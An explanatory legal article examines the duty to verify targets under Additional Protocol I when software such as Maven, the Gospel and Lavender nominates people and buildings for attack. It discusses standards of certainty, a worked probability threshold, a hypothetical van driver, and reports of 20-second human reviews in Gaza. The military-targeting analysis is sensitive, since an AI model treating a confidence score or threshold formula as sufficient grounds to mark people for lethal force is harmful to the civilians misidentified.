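# Human verification of machine-nominated targets and the duty of precaution in attack

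## What is target verification, and how does a machine nominate a target?

Target verification is the check an armed force makes before an attack that it may lawfully strike the intended person or object. The law of armed conflict, also known as international humanitarian law, has required this check by treaty since 1977. For most of that time people both found and checked the targets, but software now does much of the finding. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes a US Army demonstration in which 20 people using the Maven Smart System, a platform that speeds up the targeting process, did work that had taken a team of 2,000 in 2003. People still do the checking, and press reports have described approvals that took seconds.

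### The rule and whom it binds

Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949, sets out the duty to verify. Those who "plan or decide upon an attack" must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective, that it is neither a civilian nor a civilian object, that it has no special protection of the kind hospitals have, and that nothing else in the Protocol forbids the attack. "Feasible" means practicable or practically possible in the circumstances at the time, taking into account both humanitarian and military considerations.

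States disagreed from the start about which individuals "plan or decide" on an attack. At the conference that drafted the Protocol, Switzerland and Austria argued that only the higher levels of command could realistically carry these obligations. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, finds that most states have since rejected that reading, and Switzerland withdrew its reservation on the point in 2005. The British military manual assigns responsibility to anyone with discretion in how the attack proceeds, from commanders-in-chief down to single soldiers who open fire on their own initiative. By that test, a reviewer (the person who accepts or rejects a target that software has proposed) would seem to carry the duty whenever a rejection would stop the strike. A reviewer without that power probably would not, and the duty would then rest entirely on their superiors.

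The Protocol is a treaty, so it binds only the states that have joined it. It covers international armed conflicts, which are mostly wars between states. The United States and Israel have not joined, but the duty still applies to them under customary law, the rules that bind states because states generally follow them and accept them as law. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which acts as guardian of humanitarian law, listed the duty as Rule 16 in its 2005 study of customary law.

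Sari treats the rule as settled customary law. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, calls its customary status "likely", both in wars between states and in conflicts with armed groups. Domestic practice in the two non-parties favours Sari's view. The US Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual* requires attackers to confirm that the person or object they are about to attack is the intended target. Israel's Supreme Court held in 2006 that the army needs "most thoroughly verified" information before attacking a civilian it accuses of taking part in the fighting.

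### Military objectives and civilians

Under Article 52(2) of the Protocol, an object must meet two conditions to count as a military objective. It must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and its destruction, capture or neutralisation must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. An ammunition depot will almost always qualify, but a bakery will not unless it is being used for something like storing rockets. Because the circumstances at the time count, a depot that the enemy emptied last month may no longer qualify, even if the intelligence on it was accurate before then.

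Airports, power grids and communication networks often serve both soldiers and civilians. NATO's 2021 targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9*, requires staff to analyse such "dual-use" objects carefully, using current information. If doubt remains about whether an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes contributes to military action, it is presumed not to.

The Protocol defines a civilian as anyone who does not belong to the armed forces of a party to the conflict. Those forces include militias and other organised groups fighting under the party's command. According to the ICRC's online casebook, civilians keep their protection from direct attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part ...". Article 57 uses "objectives" for people as well as things, so "military objective" also covers people an attacker may lawfully target. Because the Protocol defines civilians by exclusion, Sari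 recommends reversing the order of the treaty text, so that the attacker asks first whether the person or object qualifies as a military objective and only then whether another rule forbids the attack.

An attacker applies the principle of distinction, which allows attacks only on military objectives, by verifying targets before firing. Verification must also come before the proportionality assessment, which weighs expected civilian harm against anticipated military advantage, because an attacker cannot estimate the advantage of destroying a target without knowing what it is.

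### Software that recommends and weapons that choose

A decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends targets or actions but applies no force itself. Such systems are older than the current interest in AI. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, give the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, and always returns the same answer for the same input. Newer systems find statistical patterns in large amounts of data, and users often struggle to follow how an input led to an output. Some only filter and flag information, while others forecast events such as enemy troop movements. A system nominates a target when it recommends a particular person or object for attack.

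Reported systems nominate targets in different ways. Project Maven, a US programme, applies computer vision to drone video and satellite imagery to detect, classify and track objects. Israel's Habsora ("the Gospel"), according to press accounts that Sari cites, cross-references telecommunications, imagery and location data, and might for instance confirm that a flagged telephone is at a particular address before it generates an alert. Lavender, another Israeli system, reportedly rated most residents of Gaza from 1 to 100 as possible members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and everyone above a set threshold became a proposed target. This account comes from a 2024 article in *+972 Magazine* that Wolf uses as an illustration without vouching for it.

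Someone has to choose that threshold. A lower one produces a longer list that includes more civilians whose data happen to resemble a fighter's, while a higher one lists fewer civilians but misses more real fighters. A civilian or civilian object that the system wrongly classifies as a target is a false positive. Any threshold that still yields a useful list will probably leave some false positives, and part of the reviewer's job is to catch them.

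An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and engages targets itself once someone activates it. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) examines a draft text that the chair of a UN expert group put forward in June 2026. The draft describes a weapon with components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention by a human operator. The Israeli-made Harpy is an existing example. Its operators can launch it into an area without knowing where any target is. It then circles, compares the radar signals it picks up with a stored library of enemy air-defence radars, and dives on a radar that matches, or aborts if the radar stops transmitting.

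The difference matters legally and practically because of what happens after a mistake. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian object for a target will attack it unless something intervenes. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, point out that the same mistake by a decision-support system does harm only if a person both believes the output and acts on it. Armed forces rely heavily on this point. The US admiral Brad Cooper wrote in March 2026 that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot," in a post that went on to praise AI tools for reducing processes that took hours or days to seconds.

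The distinction between a decision-support system and an autonomous weapon is not always clear in practice. The Patriot air-defence missile has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage, and an automatic mode, in which the system does so independently, so it can fall into either category depending on its setting. Blanchard and Bruun also warn that a decision-support system can effectively become an autonomous weapon if its operator passively approves whatever it recommends. Nadibaidze and colleagues are wary of the word "support" for a similar reason, since it implies that the software strengthens human judgement.

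### A warehouse, from detection to strike

NATO's procedure for deliberate targeting, meaning planned strikes on targets that staff have developed and approved in advance, shows roughly where people are involved, though other armed forces divide the stages differently. In NATO doctrine, calling something a "target" does not imply that anyone may lawfully attack it, and a legal assessment must come before any engagement.

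A hypothetical warehouse on the edge of a town illustrates how a machine nominates a target. Well before anyone notices the warehouse, the North Atlantic Council, NATO's governing body, has approved the broad sets of targets that commanders may consider, including ammunition supply. Software then compares this week's satellite images with last month's, detects lorries arriving at night, and links two telephones at the site to an enemy supply unit. It generates an alert that labels the warehouse a probable ammunition store and gives a confidence score. The warehouse is now a machine-nominated target, though no person has looked at it. People still shaped the result by choosing the data sources and setting the score at which the software raises an alert.

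The first person to see the alert is probably an intelligence analyst. In the next step, target development, analysts build a file that identifies, locates and describes the warehouse and explains its function and its significance to the enemy. This is the natural point to ask who owns the warehouse and whether, for example, a food wholesaler rents half of it. If the file is good enough, the warehouse goes on a list of candidates awaiting validation.

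Intelligence staff next check the accuracy of the information in the file, a step called quality control. Software helps less here because, as Sari observes, judging the credibility of intelligence usually takes a qualitative assessment that is hard to formalise. In the warehouse case, a careful officer might discover that the link between the telephones and the supply unit came from one informant with a grudge.

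The next step is validation, in which the force formally checks a proposed target against the law and its rules of engagement. In NATO's system, a board chaired by the joint force commander or a delegate does this, with support from operations, intelligence and legal staff. If the board accepts that the warehouse is a lawful military objective, it places the building on the joint target list, or on a restricted list if conditions apply, such as a ban on daytime strikes. If the file had shown a clinic there, the building would belong on the no-strike list. NATO also wants formal records of these decisions and the advice behind them, which can later show what the board considered.

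NATO uses "nomination" for a later step, in which staff put forward validated targets for the coming period of operations. Planners then work out which weapon would be suitable and estimate the harm to civilians nearby, which informs the proportionality assessment. The commander decides whether to approve the strike. Approval puts the warehouse on a prioritised list that serves as a formal order to attack.

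The people who carry out the strike make the final check. Before they fire, they need positive identification, which NATO describes as "reasonable certainty" that the target is a valid military objective, in both function and location. An error at this stage can undo all the earlier work. Wolf gives the example of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which was bombed during the Kosovo war because the attackers mistook it for a different building, not because they misjudged the legal status of an embassy. If it becomes apparent at any time that the warehouse is not a military objective, those in charge have to cancel or suspend the attack.

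The warehouse therefore passes before an analyst, the quality-control staff, a board with legal support, a commander and a crew. How much protection this gives depends on whether each of them examines the building afresh or relies on a file that software largely filled in. Sari finds that automated tools are used at every stage of the cycle, though no existing system runs all of it. Some tools leave people free to decide, while others may limit them to confirming what the machine has proposed.

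The process can also be much shorter. According to *+972*, a person proposed by Lavender went on the target list after a single check to confirm that the target was male. Urgent strikes follow a shorter procedure in any case. Because people, unlike buildings, move, Wolf separates classifying someone as a member of an armed group from later establishing that the individual at a given place is that person. Another program, "Where's Daddy?", reportedly handled the second task by alerting operators when a listed person reached home.

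Article 57 does not specify which of these checks an attacker must make or how long each should take. The drafters left this open on purpose. The ICRC explained at the conference that it had proposed flexible wording so that states could make the rule more precise to suit how their own forces were organised. Afghanistan recorded its regret that commanders in the field would get no more specific guidance. A reviewer who approves a machine-nominated target in a few seconds therefore breaks no time limit, though the review may still be inadequate.

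## What must an attacker do to verify a target?

Article 57 prescribes no particular checks, but the word "verify" implies some work, which Sari divides into four steps. The attacker gathers information about the proposed target, assesses its reliability, decides whether the target belongs to a category that may lawfully be attacked, and confirms that the person or object about to be attacked is the one examined in the earlier steps. Sari calls this last step individuation. His paper is about autonomous weapons, but he takes the steps from the treaty, so they apply equally to targets proposed by a person or a decision-support system.

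Article 57(2)(a)(i) expressly states only the legal step, which Sari calls legal characterisation. He derives the other three steps from the meaning of the article's words, its drafting history and state practice.

### Where the unstated steps come from

To verify a statement is to establish it by evidence, so an attacker needs evidence about the target. The ICRC's commentary on its 1973 draft of the Protocol named ground and aerial reconnaissance as ways to identify a target, and it ruled out an attack by a force that had no idea whether a military objective was there or where it was. When the United Kingdom joined the Protocol in 1998, it declared that commanders decide on the basis of information from all sources reasonably available to them at the time. Some of that information must concern the wider situation. For example, a photograph of a remote bridge cannot show whether destroying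 it would hinder the enemy, and the bridge is a military objective only if destroying it would offer a definite military advantage.

Verifying information, in the ordinary sense, means testing its accuracy, so collecting it is not enough. The Protocol's rules on doubt also presuppose that the attacker has judged how much confidence the material deserves. The US *Law of War Manual* lists a review of the accuracy and reliability of the supporting information first among feasible precautions. Denmark's military manual calls for several types of information, preferably independent of one another, and the *Air and Missile Warfare Manual*, a restatement of the law by a group of experts, tells attackers to allow for enemy disinformation. An officer who merely reads in a file that a telephone belongs to a fighter, and agrees, has not yet tested the information in any of these ways.

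The rule's wording requires the attacker to verify each target individually. The attacker must verify the status of "the objectives to be attacked" and that the Protocol does not prohibit attacking "them". The ICRC's 1958 draft rules were more explicit, requiring that targets be military objectives and that they be "duly identified". The mistaken bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade was a failure to identify the target correctly.

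Legal characterisation, which the treaty does state as a step, is often harder than it looks because the same observation can support opposite conclusions. *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (Schmitt and Schauss, 2019) describes a man walking towards an insurgent camp with a weapon. He may be a member of the group, or he may be carrying the weapon for protection in a lawless area. Better cameras would not settle the question because he is already known to be armed.

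Sari's list is a scholar's reconstruction, and others divide the same work differently. The Australian lawyer Ian Henderson describes two stages, gathering information and then assessing it, and Australian military doctrine speaks of locating, observing and assessing a target. Nobody in this literature seems to think that an attacker could skip any of Sari's steps, but how well each step must be done is less settled. Marchant's *Know Your Enemy* (2019), which compares American, British and German practice, finds that humanitarian law does not define the role of intelligence, even though every targeting decision relies on it. Marchant argues that better surveillance technology has tightened the standard over two decades, but concedes that the position is far from clear.

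### One person or object at a time

Software that nominates targets works with categories. It compares a vehicle with a profile of rocket launchers, or a telephone user with a profile of group members. Nobody disputes that rocket launchers are military objectives, but an attacker also needs to know whether the shape on the screen is a launcher or a lorry. Sari argues that Article 57 concerns this second question.

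Several texts support him. The Protocol prohibits attacks that are not directed at "a specific military objective", and its rules on doubt refer to "a person" and "an object" in the singular. The 1958 draft referred to "the objective, or objectives, to be attacked", and the 1973 commentary called for identification "in a given case". Categories still had a role, since the commentary to the 1958 draft said the attacker should ensure that the particular target belonged to a category of generally recognised military importance.

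International criminal courts have taken the same approach. In *Strugar* (2005), a case about the shelling of the Old Town of Dubrovnik, the Yugoslavia tribunal did not accept a bare assertion that enemy forces might have been inside the walls. According to Sari, the judges looked for credible intelligence to support treating the specific target as military and found none. General Dragomir Milošević, whose troops besieged Sarajevo, argued on appeal that his forces had fired into areas full of military objectives. The Appeals Chamber replied in 2009 that the law does not require anyone to label areas as civilian or military, and that attackers must draw the distinction "on a case-by-case basis". It therefore held that a general claim to have targeted "military zones" across a city was "bound to fail", according to the extract in *Civilian zones*, an entry in the case-law database of the tribunal's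 successor, the IRMCT.

Sari reports that the judges in the 2019 *Karadžić* appeal asked whether the attacker could reasonably have believed, in the circumstances and on the information available, that the object was contributing effectively to military action.

The courts that tried these three men were deciding whether attacks on civilians were crimes, not whether the men had failed to verify a target. The judgments therefore support Sari's reading of Article 57 indirectly, by showing what the underlying rule of distinction requires an attacker to tell apart.

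The Israeli Supreme Court addressed the duty to verify more directly in *Public Committee against Torture in Israel v. Government of Israel*, known as the *Targeted Killings* case. The petitioners challenged the state's policy of killing members of armed organisations in the West Bank and Gaza. By their count, the policy had killed close to 300 members and about 150 civilians near them by the end of 2005. Barak (2006), who wrote the lead judgment, declined to call such killings always lawful or always unlawful. He required the army to have thoroughly verified information about "the identity and activity" of the civilian in question, and described its burden of proof as "heavy". Identity and activity are facts about an individual, so information about the organisation cannot establish them. Barak also required an independent investigation after each strike into how precisely the army had identified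 its target.

National manuals make the same distinction. Norway's refers to locating "the right person", and under the US manual, being a male of military age is not by itself a sufficient basis for attack.

A system's track record is evidence about each person it nominates. If nine in ten of its past nominations proved correct, the next one is probably correct too, and an attacker who ignored the record would be careless. But because the record is the same for everyone on the list, a reviewer can't use it to tell the nine fighters from the one civilian, whom the individual assessment exists to protect.

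### An obligation of effort

The duty applies to anyone with discretion in an attack, so several people may owe it at once and divide the work. In NATO's planned process, Sari holds the commander who approves the final list responsible for the adequacy of all the preceding verification. This seems to mean that commanders may rely on others' work but need some basis for believing it was done. The duty is not met if everyone who handles a file assumes that somebody else checked it.

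The duty to verify a target is a duty of conduct, so an attacker must make the required effort but does not have to guarantee the result. States considered a duty of result and rejected it. The 1973 draft contained two versions of the rule. Under the first, those who plan or decide upon an attack "shall ensure" that the objectives are duly identified as military objectives. Under the second, they "shall take all reasonable steps to ensure" it, which the ICRC noted in its commentary gave the military command greater scope. Two years earlier, government experts had already complained that an identification requirement would be too heavy a burden on commanders who lacked the information to be certain.

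At the diplomatic conference, the United Kingdom preferred the second version because "shall ensure" implied an absolute obligation that it considered unrealistic. Belgium relied on the civil-law distinction between a duty to use certain means and a duty to achieve a certain outcome. A doctor, for example, normally promises competent treatment and not a cure. The conference settled on "everything feasible".

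The duty to verify a target concerns what the attacker did before the strike, so an attacker who did everything feasible and still killed a civilian by mistake has not breached it. An attacker who approved a target without checking has breached it, even if the person killed turns out to have been a fighter. A force therefore cannot defend a review procedure simply by showing that most of its strikes hit the right people.

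"Everything" is still a demanding standard. Sari reads it as requiring attackers to systematically use the most effective means reasonably available to obtain the most reliable information possible. If an analyst has the access and time to confirm a telephone's owner by opening a second database, the duty seems to include that step.

### Verification until the strike

The duty to verify a target continues until the attack begins. Michael Bothe, Karl Josef Partsch and Waldemar Solf, who took part in the conference and later wrote a commentary on the Protocol, describe a "continuing obligation" to give high priority to collecting and evaluating timely target intelligence. The British manual requires constant review of target lists and gives the example of an enemy headquarters that moves. The building it left is no longer a military objective, even if it is still on the list.

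Sari reports that the Danish and Norwegian manuals state explicitly that placing someone on an approved list does not discharge the duty to verify. The Norwegian manual adds that an attacker who loses sight of a person must identify that person again before attacking. Approval is not enough partly because it can come days or weeks before the strike. It is also because a validation board examines a target folder, which describes a person or object, and that description can be accurate even if the crew is looking at something else.

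Any machine nomination can therefore go out of date. A system may nominate a man on Monday, based on three months of telephone records, and send an alert about his location on Thursday. By then he may have given the telephone to a relative, left the group or surrendered. A reviewer who approved him on Monday relied on that day's facts, so someone has to be able to notice what has changed since.

### How sure must the attacker be?

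Under Article 50(1) of the Protocol, anyone whose status is in doubt "shall be considered to be a civilian". Article 52(3) contains a matching presumption for houses, schools and other objects normally used for civilian purposes. Read literally, these rules would prohibit an attack whenever there was any doubt about the target's status.

The ICRC's 1987 commentary comes close to that reading. It says that those who plan or decide upon an attack must call for additional information even where there is "only slight doubt". Many lawyers reject this standard, although it does not forbid the attack outright. Sari cites critics who reply that intelligence in war is rarely complete, and that slight doubt almost always exists where an enemy hides among civilians.

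The delegates who drafted the rule did not define how much doubt requires an attacker to presume that a person is a civilian. Schmitt and Schauss recount that Australia proposed keeping the presumption until someone had established otherwise. Belgium and the United Kingdom wanted it to last until there were reasonable grounds to suppose that the person was about to commit a hostile act. The delegates adopted neither proposal.

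States have since set different standards for how certain an attacker must be. The United Kingdom presumes that a person is a civilian only if "substantial doubt" remains after the available information has been assessed, and says this rule does not override a commander's duty to protect the troops or preserve the military situation. Norway permits an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful. France and Spain require "reasonable certainty", and the French manual requires it both when staff analyse the target and again before any engagement.

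The United States requires an honest, good-faith belief based on the information available, and its manual rules out attacks based on "merely hypothetical or speculative considerations". In the 2016 edition, the Department of Defense denied that the Protocol's two rules on doubt were customary law, a position Schmitt and Schauss consider mistaken. The department moved closer to those rules in July 2023, when it revised the manual to instruct commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

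These formulas would often lead to the same answer, but they differ when the evidence is weak. If analysts put the chance that a house is a command post at 60%, Norway's wording would allow the attack. "Reasonable certainty" probably would not, and a British commander would have to decide whether a 40% chance of destroying a family home counts as substantial doubt.

Internal military rules add to the confusion about how certain an attacker must be. American forces in Afghanistan and Iraq needed positive identification before firing, which their rules defined as "reasonable certainty" that the target was legitimate. Schmitt and Schauss argue that this requirement was largely a matter of policy, and that rules of engagement are sometimes stricter than the law. For example, a 2013 US policy required "near certainty" for counterterrorism strikes outside areas of active hostilities. A force can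 therefore break its own rules without breaking the law, though the wording of those rules doesn't prove that it has complied with the law.

### A standard that moves with the stakes

Many lawyers now think it is a mistake to look for one fixed threshold of certainty. The ICRC's 2009 guidance on civilians who take part in hostilities says the standard must reflect the certainty "that can reasonably be achieved in the circumstances", taking into account the available intelligence, the urgency and the harm an error would cause.

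Geoffrey Corn, an American law professor, borrows from the US Constitution's rules on searches, under which the police need more evidence for a greater intrusion. In his scheme, as Schmitt and Schauss describe it, reasonable suspicion is enough to attack enemy soldiers and their equipment in a conventional war. An attacker needs more evidence to attack an object that normally serves civilians, and still more to attack a civilian who is supposedly taking part in the fighting.

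Adil Haque, another law professor, sets a minimum standard of evidence that applies to every person. The evidence that someone is a lawful target must clearly outweigh the evidence that the person is protected, and it must be substantial enough to justify any belief at all. Above that minimum, he requires more certainty when sparing a real fighter would be less dangerous. He argues that mistakenly killing an innocent person is morally worse than mistakenly sparing someone who may go on to kill.

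Schmitt and Schauss weigh the value of the target against the risk of a mistake. Under their approach, an attack is lawful when the value of the desired military effect, multiplied by the probability of achieving it, exceeds the value of the unintended harm, multiplied by the probability of causing it. The probability of achieving the effect combines the chance that the identification is correct, the chance that the strike kills or destroys the target, and the degree to which doing so would bring about the desired effect. The probability of unintended harm combines the chance of misidentification with the chance that the strike is lethal.

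A simplified case shows what this implies. When the target is a person, the strike is usually as lethal to a civilian as to a fighter, so that factor cancels out. Let A stand for the military value of the effect, H for the weight given to killing a civilian by mistake, and p for the probability that the identification is correct. If killing the right person is sure to bring about the effect, the condition becomes:

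p > H ÷ (A + H)

If the military gain (A) and the harm of a mistake (H) are equal, the attacker has to be more than 50% sure of the target. If the harm is four times the gain, the threshold rises to 80%. It also rises if the group could easily replace the target. If A and H are equal but killing him would probably achieve only half the hoped-for effect, the threshold is about 67%.

The formula gives troubling results when the military gain far outweighs the harm of a mistake. If the gain weighs four times as much, the break-even point is a 20% chance of being right, so the formula would justify attacking someone just above that threshold, who is far more likely to be a civilian than a fighter. Schmitt and Schauss do not offer such calculations. They call their ideas tentative, warn against applying the formula mechanically, and accept that purely speculative attacks are unlawful. But they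 also say that disrupting an enemy's command during ongoing fighting may justify an attack despite "a significant likelihood of misidentification".

This is hard to reconcile with Article 50(1). A presumption that a person is a civilian would mean little if an attacker could override it while the evidence still suggested the person was one. Haque's approach fits the text better because it lets the standard rise with the circumstances but never fall below a clear balance of evidence. Schmitt and Schauss's strongest contribution is probably the other half of their argument, that attacking a low-ranking fighter of little military value requires more certainty than attacking a commander.

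### What a machine's score can tell a reviewer

No treaty or manual expresses these standards as a percentage. The drafters did not specify the level of doubt, and states disagree about it. If the required certainty depends on the target's importance and the consequences of a mistake, no single figure could be right for every attack. Schmitt and Schauss add that nobody can express the value of a military effect precisely in numbers.

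The score at which a force sets its system to raise an alert therefore has no special legal meaning. A uniform cut-off also fits poorly with a standard of evidence that varies with the target. If the force accepts everyone who scores above 80, it treats a suspected brigade commander and a suspected messenger alike, though the messenger's lower military value calls for stronger evidence.

A score may show only that a person resembles known fighters more than most people do, not how likely that person is to be a fighter. When a system rates people from 1 to 100, a rating of 85 need not mean that 85 of every 100 people with that rating are fighters. Someone would have to compare past scores with verified outcomes to find out how often a rating of 85 is correct, and verified outcomes are scarce in war.

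Even a score that did correspond to a real probability would cover only part of what the law requires an attacker to assess. Sari notes that trained recognition systems classify targets by features that stand in for the legally relevant ones. Frequent changes of telephone, for instance, might stand in for membership of an armed group. The attacker then also has to assess how well the feature tracks the legal category. Haque's second condition matters here too, because a high score based on one telephone's records may point strongly in one direction and still rest on too little evidence to support a belief about anyone. The score also cannot show that the man now in the house is the man whom the system rated last month.

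A reviewer can still use a score as one piece of information if they know roughly what went into it and how often it is wrong for people like the one in question. Lawyers and engineers have not settled how to handle such uncertainty. The Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) reports that the issue drew significant discussion at a May 2025 symposium on the law of future warfare.

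### The van driver

Suppose a system uses telephone and location records to score every resident of a city, and lists anyone who scores above 80 as a probable member of an armed group. A van driver in his thirties scores 87. His phone has called three known members, and twice a week it spends ten minutes at a building where the group stores weapons. He is there to deliver bread to the guards, but no one reviewing the case knows this. The force proposes to strike him at home.

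Gathering information would mean finding out who he is and what he carries, ideally from a source other than his telephone. A few hours of drone video might show trays of bread, crates, or nothing useful.

To assess reliability, the reviewer would first note that the calls and the stops come from the same handset. They are therefore not independent evidence, and both fail if the telephone belongs to his brother. The reviewer would also want to know how old the records are, and whether a person or another program classified the three contacts as members.

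Whether a person is a lawful target depends partly on a disputed point of law. Schmitt and Schauss hold that an attacker may target any member of an organised armed group, whereas the ICRC limits this to members with a "continuous combat function". A driver who belongs to the group but only brings food would be a lawful target on the first view but probably not on the second. Schmitt and Widmar (2014), in *On Target*, list fighters who are wounded, have been captured or have surrendered among the exceptions to the rule that combatants may be attacked because of their status.

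If the driver is not a member, he is a civilian, and an attack on him is lawful only while he takes a direct part in hostilities. Barak held that a civilian who drives ammunition to the place where fighters will use it takes a direct part, and that one who sells them food does not. On Barak's reading, someone who took part once and then broke with the group regains protection, but someone who has made the group his "home" does not regain it by resting between attacks. The telephone records are consistent with all of these possibilities.

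An alert that the telephone has reached the driver's address shows only where the telephone is. The crew would still need some reason to think that the man in the house is the driver and that nothing has changed his status since the approval.

The only check that *+972 Magazine* reported for Lavender was confirming that the target was male. The table shows what this check would contribute in the driver's case.

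| Step | What the driver's case calls for | What confirming his sex adds |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | His identity, his cargo and his links to the group | One fact about him |
| Assessing reliability | Whose telephone it is, how old the records are, whether the sources are independent | A warning if the telephone's user turns out to be a woman |
| Legal characterisation | Membership and role, or direct participation at the time | Nothing, since no legal category depends on sex |
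| Individuation | A match between the man assessed and the man in the house | Excludes women, but no other man |

The check lets a reviewer catch some mistakes quickly. If the group has no female fighters and the voice on the telephone is a woman's, the system has probably made a mistake. But the check doesn't address the legal question, and it tests the rest only by looking for one kind of mismatch, so the bread driver and his brother would both pass it.

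## How long do reviewers reportedly spend, and on how many targets?

The best-known figure for review time, about 20 seconds per target, comes from one anonymous Israeli officer. He was among six intelligence officers whom the journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed for *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation published by +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call. All six had served in the Gaza war and had worked directly with AI that generated targets. The Guardian also reported the remark about 20 seconds, but according to the summary in Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza* (2024), it was quoting the same officers, so its report does not independently corroborate the figure.

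Outsiders have little to check the testimony against. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that nobody can fully judge such claims unless the military gives access to its systems.

### What the officers said about Lavender

Lavender learned what known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad had in common, then looked for the same features in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and scored each person from 1 to 100. The army varied the threshold for attack. On days when targets ran out, "we attacked at a lower threshold," according to a senior officer whom +972 Magazine calls B.

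Four of the six officers said that Lavender had marked some 37,000 people. B. described this as the peak and said the number changed all the time, depending on how broadly the army defined a Hamas operative. Under the broader definitions, the list included police officers and civil defence workers. Arab News reported that Israeli and US intelligence had put Hamas's strength before the war at 25,000 to 30,000, which is fewer than Lavender marked at its peak. Islamic Jihad's fighters may account for part of the difference.

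Before the war, the army planned such strikes only against senior commanders. For each one, officers cross-checked the evidence that he was a senior member and found out where he lived and when he was at home. Several people discussed the target and a legal adviser approved it. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the army made every member of the group's military wing a target regardless of rank, and the list grew from a few dozen names to tens of thousands.

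B. said he "would invest 20 seconds for each target at this stage" and did dozens every day. He spent that time confirming that the target was male, and hearing a voice was usually enough. If the target was male, B. had permission to bomb him, "subject to an examination of collateral damage". He said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

The 20 seconds therefore cover only the check on the target's identity, not the whole time between nomination and strike, and they apply only to junior members. Another officer, who defended the practice, said verifying the information was worth an officer's time only when the target was a senior commander. The figure rests on B.'s recollection alone, and elsewhere in the article he speaks of "just a few seconds". At 20 seconds each, 60 checks take 20 minutes, so the number of checks he describes would not by itself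 have forced him to keep them so short, though he presumably had other duties.

The reported error rate comes from a test early in the war. Intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected, and found that it had correctly identified affiliation with Hamas in 90% of cases. The army then authorised general use of Lavender's lists. +972 Magazine concludes that 10% of the people on the lists did not belong to Hamas's military wing, but affiliation with Hamas is a broader category than membership of its military wing. If the staff counted a police officer as affiliated, the share of false positives was higher than 10%. The rate would also have changed whenever the army moved the threshold.

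The officers disagree about when this happened. Some said the army approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war. An officer called E. said the mass bombing of junior members took place only in the first week or two, which would put most of it before the approval. In a third account, the list grew to tens of thousands a few weeks later, when Israeli brigades entered Gaza. Sources said that by April 2024 the army had stopped mass-producing such targets. The 20-second checks B. described were therefore a practice of the early war, but exactly how long the practice lasted is uncertain.

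### The Gospel

The Gospel proposes buildings and other structures, while Lavender marks people. The Israeli military has been more open about the Gospel than about Lavender. According to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023), the military says it uses AI to select many of its targets in real time and that the Gospel has helped it find enemy fighters and equipment quickly while reducing civilian casualties. In a November 2023 statement, quoted in an article archived by the AI Incident Database, the military acknowledged "the use of automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace".

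An earlier +972 report, summarised by The Conversation, said that the Gospel generates targets "almost automatically". Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four digital tools that Israel uses in Gaza, including the Gospel and Lavender, and found that they rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. B.'s figure of 20 seconds is for reviewing people on Lavender's lists and does not cover the buildings that the Gospel nominates.

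### What the Israeli military disputes

The Israeli military (IDF) has published its reply to the Guardian, in which it denies using artificial intelligence to identify terrorists or predict whether a person is one. It describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army may attack. It also denies that officers assess civilian harm by category rather than strike by strike, and "outright rejects" the claim that it had a policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes.

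According to the reply, IDF directives require analysts to conduct "independent examinations" to verify that a target meets the legal definitions. This does not contradict the officers, who were describing what people did and not what the directives required. The army went further in its statement to +972 Magazine, saying that "each target is examined individually". B. had said of the same strikes, "We didn't go through them one by one". These two accounts can't both be true unless the army would count a 20-second check as an individual examination.

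The Israeli military's reply, published in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), does not mention the 20 seconds, the check that the target was male, the figure of 37,000 or the 10% error rate. It opens by calling some of the claims "baseless in fact", without specifying which. This could cover any of the four, so the military has not conceded them, but it has not offered different figures either. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) observes that the military also does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a larger scale.

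The denial that any system predicts who is a terrorist is the hardest part to accept. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of the data science and AI centre in Unit 8200, an Israeli signals intelligence unit, described a machine that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said of the May 2021 fighting in Gaza, though he stressed that people make the final decisions. The lecture is good evidence that the military had a tool that scored people, since the speaker was one of its commanders and +972 Magazine obtained the footage. The six interviews are the only evidence of how officers used such a tool in late 2023.

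The evidence within those interviews is also uneven, since four officers support the figure of 37,000 and more than one described the male-only check, but only B. said how long a review took.

### Maven in the Iran campaign

US officials have announced how many targets US forces struck in Iran, but not how anyone reviewed them.

The campaign, Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February 2026. The defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff said at a Pentagon press conference that US forces had struck over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours (Pulse, *Pentagon Details Scope of Operation Epic Fury*). Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, put the total at nearly 2,000 after less than 100 hours, as Israel National News and Rudaw reported. By late March it had reached 7,800, according to the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War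 Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026). The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day.

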